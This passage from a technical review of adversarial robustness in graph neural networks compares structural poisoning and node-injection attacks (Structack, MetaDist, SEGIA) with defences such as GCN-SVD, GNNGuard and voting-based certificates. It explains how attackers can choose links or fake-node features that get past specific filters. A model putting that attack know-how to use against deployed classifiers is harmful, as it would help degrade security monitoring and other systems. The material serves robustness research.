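| Between a hub and a neighbour of the other hub | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Between neighbours of different hubs | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The estimate is too low for some links because it assumes that a false link leaves the patterns unchanged, but it still identifies the weakness correctly. The filter removes three-quarters of a link between two peripheral nodes, the kind Structack would add, but none of a link to a hub.

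The successful attacks followed this logic. Those on GCN-SVD connected nodes with very high degree and high closeness centrality, whereas most attacks on other models used nodes with below-average degree. The attacks on GCN-SVD also changed the strong patterns more, and the weak ones less, than attacks on a GCN did.

GCN-SVD did much worse than an undefended GCN even though both keep false links to hubs, so the survival of those links doesn't fully explain the gap. The study suggests that GCN-SVD is unusually sensitive to changes at high-degree nodes. Truncation probably also contributes by weakening many genuine links at peripheral nodes, which leaves less genuine data to offset the false links that survive at full strength.

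Entezari and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem with LowBlow, their own attack on GCN-SVD. But LowBlow makes fractional changes throughout the adjacency matrix, which an attacker who can only add or remove whole links could not make. The later attacks added or removed only whole links and still did more damage.

Entezari and colleagues also argued that a defender would notice changes to the strong patterns, but a defender without a clean copy of the graph does not know what those patterns looked like before the attack. Some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN change strong patterns too, which weakens the original reason for filtering out the weak ones.

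### Can an attacker avoid leaving a mark?

The fourth premise of the case for structure-aware defence was that an attacker who knows the defender's rule cannot do as much damage with links that lack the suspicious mark. This premise is false for GCN-SVD, where the mark is a poor fit with the graph's strong patterns. Links to hubs lack this mark, yet they lowered accuracy far more than the attacks GCN-SVD was designed to stop.

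Links that avoid Structack's pattern, such as those between high-degree nodes, do less damage to an undefended GCN. This made the premise seem plausible, but researchers have to test it on the defended model because a defence changes which links do the most harm.

A defence can limit an attacker's choices even when the attacker knows how to avoid it. The adaptive attacks on GCN-SVD, GNNGuard and the Soft Median joined nodes with the same label more often than attacks on a GCN did, so these defences evidently blocked some of the links between different classes that an attacker would otherwise have preferred. Against GNNGuard and the Soft Median, attackers also removed more links, and a filter for false links cannot restore them.

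The premise has better support for scores based on shared neighbours, since attackers who avoided links that EDoG would flag were much less successful. But EDoG also uses features, and a purely structural score has not yet been tested against an attacker who plans both the links and the shared neighbours that would make them look genuine.

### If the attacker does not know the defence

A real attacker will rarely know a model's weights or even which defence it uses, since an operator can keep both secret. Attacks that depend on this knowledge may therefore seem an unfair test of a defence, especially when the concern is an attacker like Structack's, who sees only links.

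Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that fixed attacks are relevant to security for this reason. They argue for adaptive tests on the grounds that a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that others could find. An operator who relies on secrecy may have to keep changing defences as attackers learn about them.

They also found that an attack designed for one model often works on others. They took the strongest untargeted attacks on each of eight models (the seven defences and a GCN) and tried them on the other seven. Across the eight models, under both poisoning and evasion, the attack designed for a model was the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases. But many defences were also very vulnerable to an attack designed for a different model, and attacks on Pro-GNN transferred especially well. For poisoning, a combined attack on RobustGCN and Pro-GNN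 was nearly the strongest transferred attack against every model. An attacker could therefore prepare for well-known defences without knowing which one the operator had chosen.

The researchers published the altered graphs as a basic test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust. Passing the test is much less conclusive, and they noted that GCN-SVD would have partly passed if the collection had not included attacks designed for it.

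This exception also supports the objection. An attacker who knew nothing about low-rank filtering would probably not have chosen links to hubs, and GCN-SVD might have worked well against such an attacker. The evidence on transfer comes from attackers who knew the features and labels, so it doesn't show that an attacker who knew only the links could do the same.

An attacker who sees only links may find a purely structure-aware defence easier to study than one that uses node features. With the links and a guess at how many singular components the defender keeps, the attacker can run GCN-SVD's filter and see which false links would survive. They could not run GCN-Jaccard or GNNGuard, which also need the features.

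A version of Structack could link pairs of nodes from different communities whose links would survive the defence. We don't know whether this would do much damage, because the attacks that broke GCN-SVD also used features, labels and weights to choose among the surviving links. But an attacker who cannot see the features can still adapt to a defence that doesn't use them. To prevent this, an operator would have to hide either the defence's rule or part of the graph.

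### MetaDist, a stronger fixed attack

Fixed attacks have also become stronger. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) presents MetaDist, a grey-box poisoning attack that builds on Metattack. It computes changes against an undefended GCN and focuses on nodes with uncertain predictions, where a small change is most likely to cause an error.

The next table shows accuracy with a 5% budget. GAT is an undefended GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. SimPGCN is a defended model designed to preserve similarities between nodes' features.

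| Accuracy (%) | Cora, clean | Cora, Metattack | Cora, MetaDist | Polblogs, clean | Polblogs, Metattack | Polblogs, MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 75.2 | 67.2 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 68.1 |
| GAT | 84.4 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 95.4 | 88.2 | 75.6 |
| RobustGCN | 83.6 | 76.9 | 71.8 | 95.4 | 78.0 | 68.4 |
| SimPGCN | 82.0 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.0 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 95.6 | 94.3 | 85.6 |

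Pro-GNN, which combines low-rank structure with features, was the most accurate model under both attacks on both graphs. But a defence can look much more robust under one attack than another. On Polblogs, Metattack lowered Pro-GNN's accuracy by only 1.3 points, while MetaDist lowered it by 10.

On Cora, an undefended GAT withstood MetaDist almost exactly as well as Pro-GNN did. The attacker had planned the changes against a GCN, and a model that works differently may be less affected even if it has no defence. Some of the protection that defences appear to give against fixed attacks may come from the same mismatch. On Polblogs, Pro-GNN was 10 points more accurate than GAT, which is better evidence that the defence itself helped.

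MetaDist does not adapt to any of these defences, so its results don't contradict the 2022 study. But they show that an attacker who can see features and labels has a much larger advantage over Structack than earlier results suggested. On Cora, MetaDist lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 15 points, about three times as much as Structack did with the same budget. On Citeseer, where Structack had almost no effect, MetaDist lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 57.6%.

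### Fake nodes with a single link

An attacker may also know roughly how defences work without knowing which one a model uses. *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker. Its attack, SEGIA, adds fake nodes to a graph, such as counterfeit sensors in a factory network. Each fake node has only one link to a real node. The attacker expects the defender to remove links between dissimilar nodes, so it gives each fake node features similar to those of the node it joins.

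This is an evasion attack in which the attacker does not know the model's weights. The next table shows results for models protected by GNNGuard.

| Misclassification rate with GNNGuard (%) | ogbn-products | Reddit | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.1 | 18.4 | 29.1 |
| Most effective of nine other attacks | 39.2 | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| SEGIA | 75.9 | 75.7 | 73.5 |

Planning for the removal of dissimilar links made the attack more effective than planning against an ordinary GCN. But this planning cannot account for all of the attack's success, because error rates were slightly higher still, at 79% to 84%, for models trained with FLAG, a defence that does not remove links.

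The attack is also easier to notice than one link per fake node suggests. The listed budgets allowed the attacker to add a fifth more nodes: 2,099 fake nodes in a graph of 10,494, and 33,869 in one of 169,343.

The attack was much weaker on dense graphs, where one false neighbour makes little difference to a node with dozens of real ones. On two networks of products with average degrees above 30, models protected by GNNGuard misclassified only 8.4% and 6.3% of nodes.

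SEGIA can get past defences that compare features, because the attacker writes the fake nodes' features. A structural check based on shared neighbours would give every false link in this attack a score of 0, but it would give the same score to the only link of every genuine new device, so the score could not separate the two. Liang and colleagues recommend verifying where a new device comes from before adding it to the graph, and checking its behaviour against other records, such as equipment inventories.

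## Guarantees that hold whichever links are altered

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for a node cannot change if an attacker makes at most a stated number of alterations. It covers every choice of links within that limit, so it requires no assumption about centrality or similarity and holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably cannot change. It is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy after an attack is only an upper bound.

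A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same, not that it is correct. The defender does not need a clean copy of the graph. Suppose a graph already contains 20 false links, and a model trained on it makes a prediction that no 20 alterations could change. Deleting the false links is one such set of alterations, so training on the clean graph would have led to the same prediction.

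### Dividing the links and taking a vote

The main method for certifying against altered links comes from image classification. It works as follows:

1. Assign each link to one of k groups with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the link's two nodes into a group number.
2. Make k graphs. Each has all the nodes, features and labels, but only one group's links.
3. Train one model on each graph.
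4. To classify a node, let every model vote and choose the label with the most votes.

The hash function makes each link's group independent of all other links. If the defender instead assigned links to groups in turn, deleting the first link would move the rest into different groups. With a hash function, adding or removing a link alters one graph, and therefore one model and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged graph always produces the same model.

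Suppose 40 models vote for genetics and 25 for statistics. At worst, each alteration moves one vote from genetics to statistics. After any 7 alterations, genetics still wins by at least 33 votes to 32, but an eighth could reverse the result. In general, the number of safe alterations is

(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the first and second labels, and t is 1 if the second label would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

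Even a unanimous vote of k models can guarantee a prediction against at most k/2 altered links. Tolerating more alterations therefore requires more models, which leaves fewer links for each.

### PGNNCert and the cost of each alteration

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to altered links, nodes and features. Its defence, PGNNCert, takes its two ways of dividing a graph from *AGNNCert* (2025), in which a single trained model votes on several parts of a graph. PGNNCert trains a separate model on each part, because poisoning affects training.

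The edge-centric version divides links as described above. The node-centric version first splits each link into two one-way links, then groups these by the node they start from. A fake account with 100 links can then pass its data to other nodes in only one of the graphs, so it changes at most one vote. But a false link between two existing nodes can now change two votes.

Gosch and colleagues' later method, ST-GPA, covers altered links and training labels. The table shows how many votes one alteration can change in each scheme.

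| Alteration | PGNNCert, edge-centric | PGNNCert, node-centric | ST-GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adding or removing a node | as many as its links | 1 | not covered |
| Changing a node's features | as many as its links | 1 | not covered |
| Changing a training label | not covered | not covered | 1 |

PGNNCert's guarantee for features is weaker than it looks in the table. Each of its graphs contains every node's features, so changing the features of a labelled node affects the training of every model. Gosch and colleagues therefore consider this guarantee valid only for classifying whole graphs. For classifying nodes, the proof appears to hold only if the altered node is unlabelled and is not the node being classified.

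Li and colleagues tested PGNNCert on three citation networks and Amazon-C, a network of products. They trained on 30% of the nodes and used 50 models by default, which limits the guarantee to at most 25 altered links.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed | Amazon-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 8,416 | 4,732 | 44,338 | 491,722 |
| 25 links as a share of all links | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Accuracy of one GCN, no attack | 73% | 66% | 86% | 81% |
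| Edge-centric PGNNCert, no attack | 68% | 67% | 83% | 81% |
| Node-centric PGNNCert, no attack | 68% | 67% | 85% | 81% |

On Cora-ML, the node-centric version with 60 models had a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a budget of 25. Under Li and colleagues' theorem, each altered link uses up two votes, so the guarantee covers 25 added or removed nodes but only 12 links, although they describe the budget as 25 links and nodes in total.

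In another test, Metattack made 40 changes, which is more than the guarantee can ever cover with 60 models. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%, but the attack did not take the defence into account.

### Too few links to divide

Altered links cannot affect a model that ignores links, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy at every budget. A certificate against altered links is useful only if it guarantees higher accuracy than such a model. Gosch and colleagues reran node-centric PGNNCert with 60 models on citation networks, and its certified accuracy was lower than a link-free model's on every network.

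They attribute this to the sparsity of the graph. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 models can each have 50. On this dataset, voting gives a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 altered labels. The largest connected part of Cora-ML has only 7,981 links among 2,810 papers. Dividing the links into 50 groups leaves each model with about 160, so in each group at least 88% of papers have no neighbours. In their tests, a vote of GCNs became less accurate than a model that uses no links once the links were split into more than about 30 groups.

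Labels are just as scarce. Dividing the training labels of Cora-ML into 80 groups left each model with about ten labels for seven subjects. The vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

### Where ST-GPA's synthetic links come from

ST-GPA gives each model extra links to make up for those it has lost:

1. Train a GNN on one group's links, using all the features and training labels.
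2. Use this GNN to predict every node's label.
3. Add synthetic links between the pairs of nodes that it most confidently places in the same class.
4. Train a second GNN on the real and synthetic links together, and let it vote.

The main tests use 800 models, so each has about ten real links on Cora-ML. There can be up to 20 times as many synthetic links as there are links in the original graph, or about 160,000.

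The synthetic links come from features and labels, not from the pattern of links. With ten real links, the first GNN has to rely almost entirely on features. Gosch and colleagues chose this approach because modern link-prediction methods struggle when a graph has so few links.

ST-GPA's guarantee for links assumes that the features and labels are genuine. It would also be of little use on graphs without informative features, such as Polblogs, where a defender most needs to rely on structure.

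### How much does ST-GPA gain over ignoring links?

Gosch and colleagues used 30% of nodes for training. Without dividing the graph or facing an attack, their models had the following accuracies.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.8 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| Model that ignores links | 74.0 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

ST-GPA was typically 70% to 80% accurate without an attack. Its certified accuracy cannot be higher than that, so on Cora-ML it can beat the link-free model's 74% by only a few points at any budget. On Citeseer, the link-free model already did better than an ordinary GCN.

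The link-free model's 73% on Pubmed looks too low to be a fair baseline. Edge-centric PGNNCert scored 83%, although each of its 50 models had fewer than 900 links for nearly 20,000 papers. At least 90% of papers therefore had no neighbours in any given model, so those models must have relied mostly on features. A better link-free model might match or beat ST-GPA on this graph.

A stricter test would remove the real links from ST-GPA. The defender would train a link-free model, add synthetic links based on its predictions, and train a GNN on only those links. No false link could affect this procedure, whatever the attacker's budget, and it would need only one vote. The comparison with a plain link-free model doesn't show whether using ten real links per group improves on this procedure.

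Gosch and colleagues point out that, in theory, adding more groups can increase robustness without limit. But with more than twice as many groups as links, most groups would contain no links, and the guarantee would come mainly from models that use none of the real graph's links.

ST-GPA also depends on homophily. On artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of links join nodes of the same class.

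### Covering a 5% budget

The next table shows the fewest models that could cover the usual 5% budget if all of them made the same prediction. The times are estimated from Gosch and colleagues' measurements of ST-GPA on one graphics card, with as many synthetic links as the original graph has real ones. Adding more synthetic links would take longer.

| Graph | Links | 5% budget | Models needed | Estimated training time |
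|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7,981 | 399 | 798 | 25 minutes |
| Pubmed | 44,324 | 2,216 | 4,432 | 11 hours |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1,166,243 | 58,312 | 116,624 | 3 months |

The 800 models used on Cora-ML can guarantee a node's prediction against the 5% budget only if at least 799 of them agree. Smaller budgets require much less agreement. Structack went unnoticed on Cora-ML with up to 39 added links, and a lead of 79 votes would guarantee a prediction against that many. PGNNCert's 50 models could not provide this guarantee because their lead cannot exceed 50 votes.

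Guarantees that cover both altered links and altered labels are harder still to obtain. On the smaller citation networks, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten groups, and they certified hardly any predictions against even one altered link or label.

### Nodes with few links

Dividing the links among the graphs leaves a paper with one citation connected to a real neighbour in only one of them. In sparse networks, even papers with more links have no real neighbour in most of the graphs. With 800 models, a paper with 20 links has a real neighbour in the graphs of at most 20, so at least 97.5% of the votes come from models whose graphs contain none of its links.

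The difference could be larger in a dense graph. The average node in Amazon-C has about 71 links, so it keeps one or two in each of 50 graphs. A node with three links has no neighbours in at least 47 of them. Dividing the graph could add to the disadvantage low-degree nodes already have.

Structack exploits the extra weight that a false neighbour has at a low-degree node. Voting removes this extra weight, because one false link can change at most one vote in an edge-centric vote, whatever the node's degree. Low-degree nodes may still have weaker guarantees if they are harder to classify, because the models' votes will be split more often. The results for PGNNCert and ST-GPA don't break down certified accuracy by degree.

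### Random deletion as a defence against fake nodes

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, developed a different certificate for attackers who add fake nodes. The defender makes many random copies of the graph, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. In each copy, every node loses all its links with probability pₙ, and every link disappears with probability pₑ. If the attacker adds ρ nodes with up to τ links each, the chance that all the false links disappear is at least

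p = (pₙ + (1 − pₙ)(pₑ + pₙ − pₑpₙ)^τ)^ρ

In the simpler version of the method, a prediction is safe if p × (1 + lead) is greater than 1, where the lead is the difference between the top two labels' shares of the vote. With pₙ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.1, p is 0.68 for ten fake nodes with five links each, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 47 percentage points. If the defender deleted only individual links, each link would need a more than 98.6% chance of being deleted for any prediction to be safe.

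This guarantee is probabilistic. Lai and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 1,000 trained models, with 99% confidence. The next table shows results on Cora-ML for a version in which models do not vote on nodes that have lost all their links.

| Fake nodes, up to five links each | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy after an actual attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 77.5 |
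| 50 | 2.1 | 76.2 |

Without an attack, this version was 78.4% accurate. At 50 fake nodes, the two measures leave a very wide range for its true robustness.

Li and colleagues reported higher certified accuracy with node-centric PGNNCert, which also allows each fake node any number of links. Lai and colleagues' certificate does not cover Structack, which adds links between existing nodes. The version in the table also assumes no node gains more links than it already had, so it covers a paper with one citation against only one false link.

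### Links can protect against false labels

Other certificates cover labels or features but not links. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues used the fact that training a very wide neural network is equivalent to training a simpler kind of model. This let them calculate the worst possible set of altered labels exactly, but only for graphs with few labelled nodes.

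They tested the method on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers in each. With one altered label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, a GNN that spreads predictions along links, and 52.8% for GraphSAGE. It was 22.7% for a model that ignored links. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) similarly found that using links improved guarantees against small changes to the features of labelled nodes. Ignoring links to avoid false ones may therefore make a model more vulnerable to false labels and features.

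### Why the guarantees may be too pessimistic

PGNNCert and ST-GPA certify each node separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of alterations for every node, but a real attacker poisons the graph only once. Sabanayagam and colleagues showed that this difference can matter a lot when the attacker alters labels. With four of the 20 labels altered, they could not certify any prediction in any GNN when they treated each node separately. When they required the attacker to use the same four labels against all the test nodes, they could guarantee that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same in every GNN they compared.

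Voting certificates also assume that one alteration is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many altered labels each model can withstand. In the earlier vote of 40 to 25, an attacker has to change eight votes to win. If changing each vote took three alterations, the result would be safe against any 23 alterations instead of any 7.

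On CIFAR-10, ten models with this extra calculation withstood up to 26.5% more altered labels, at the median, than the usual method could guarantee with 1,000 models. An equivalent for links could help graphs even more, because a defender who needed fewer groups could leave more links in each. This equivalent would require a method for calculating how many altered links a trained GNN can withstand, and existing such methods for GNNs cover only features and labels.
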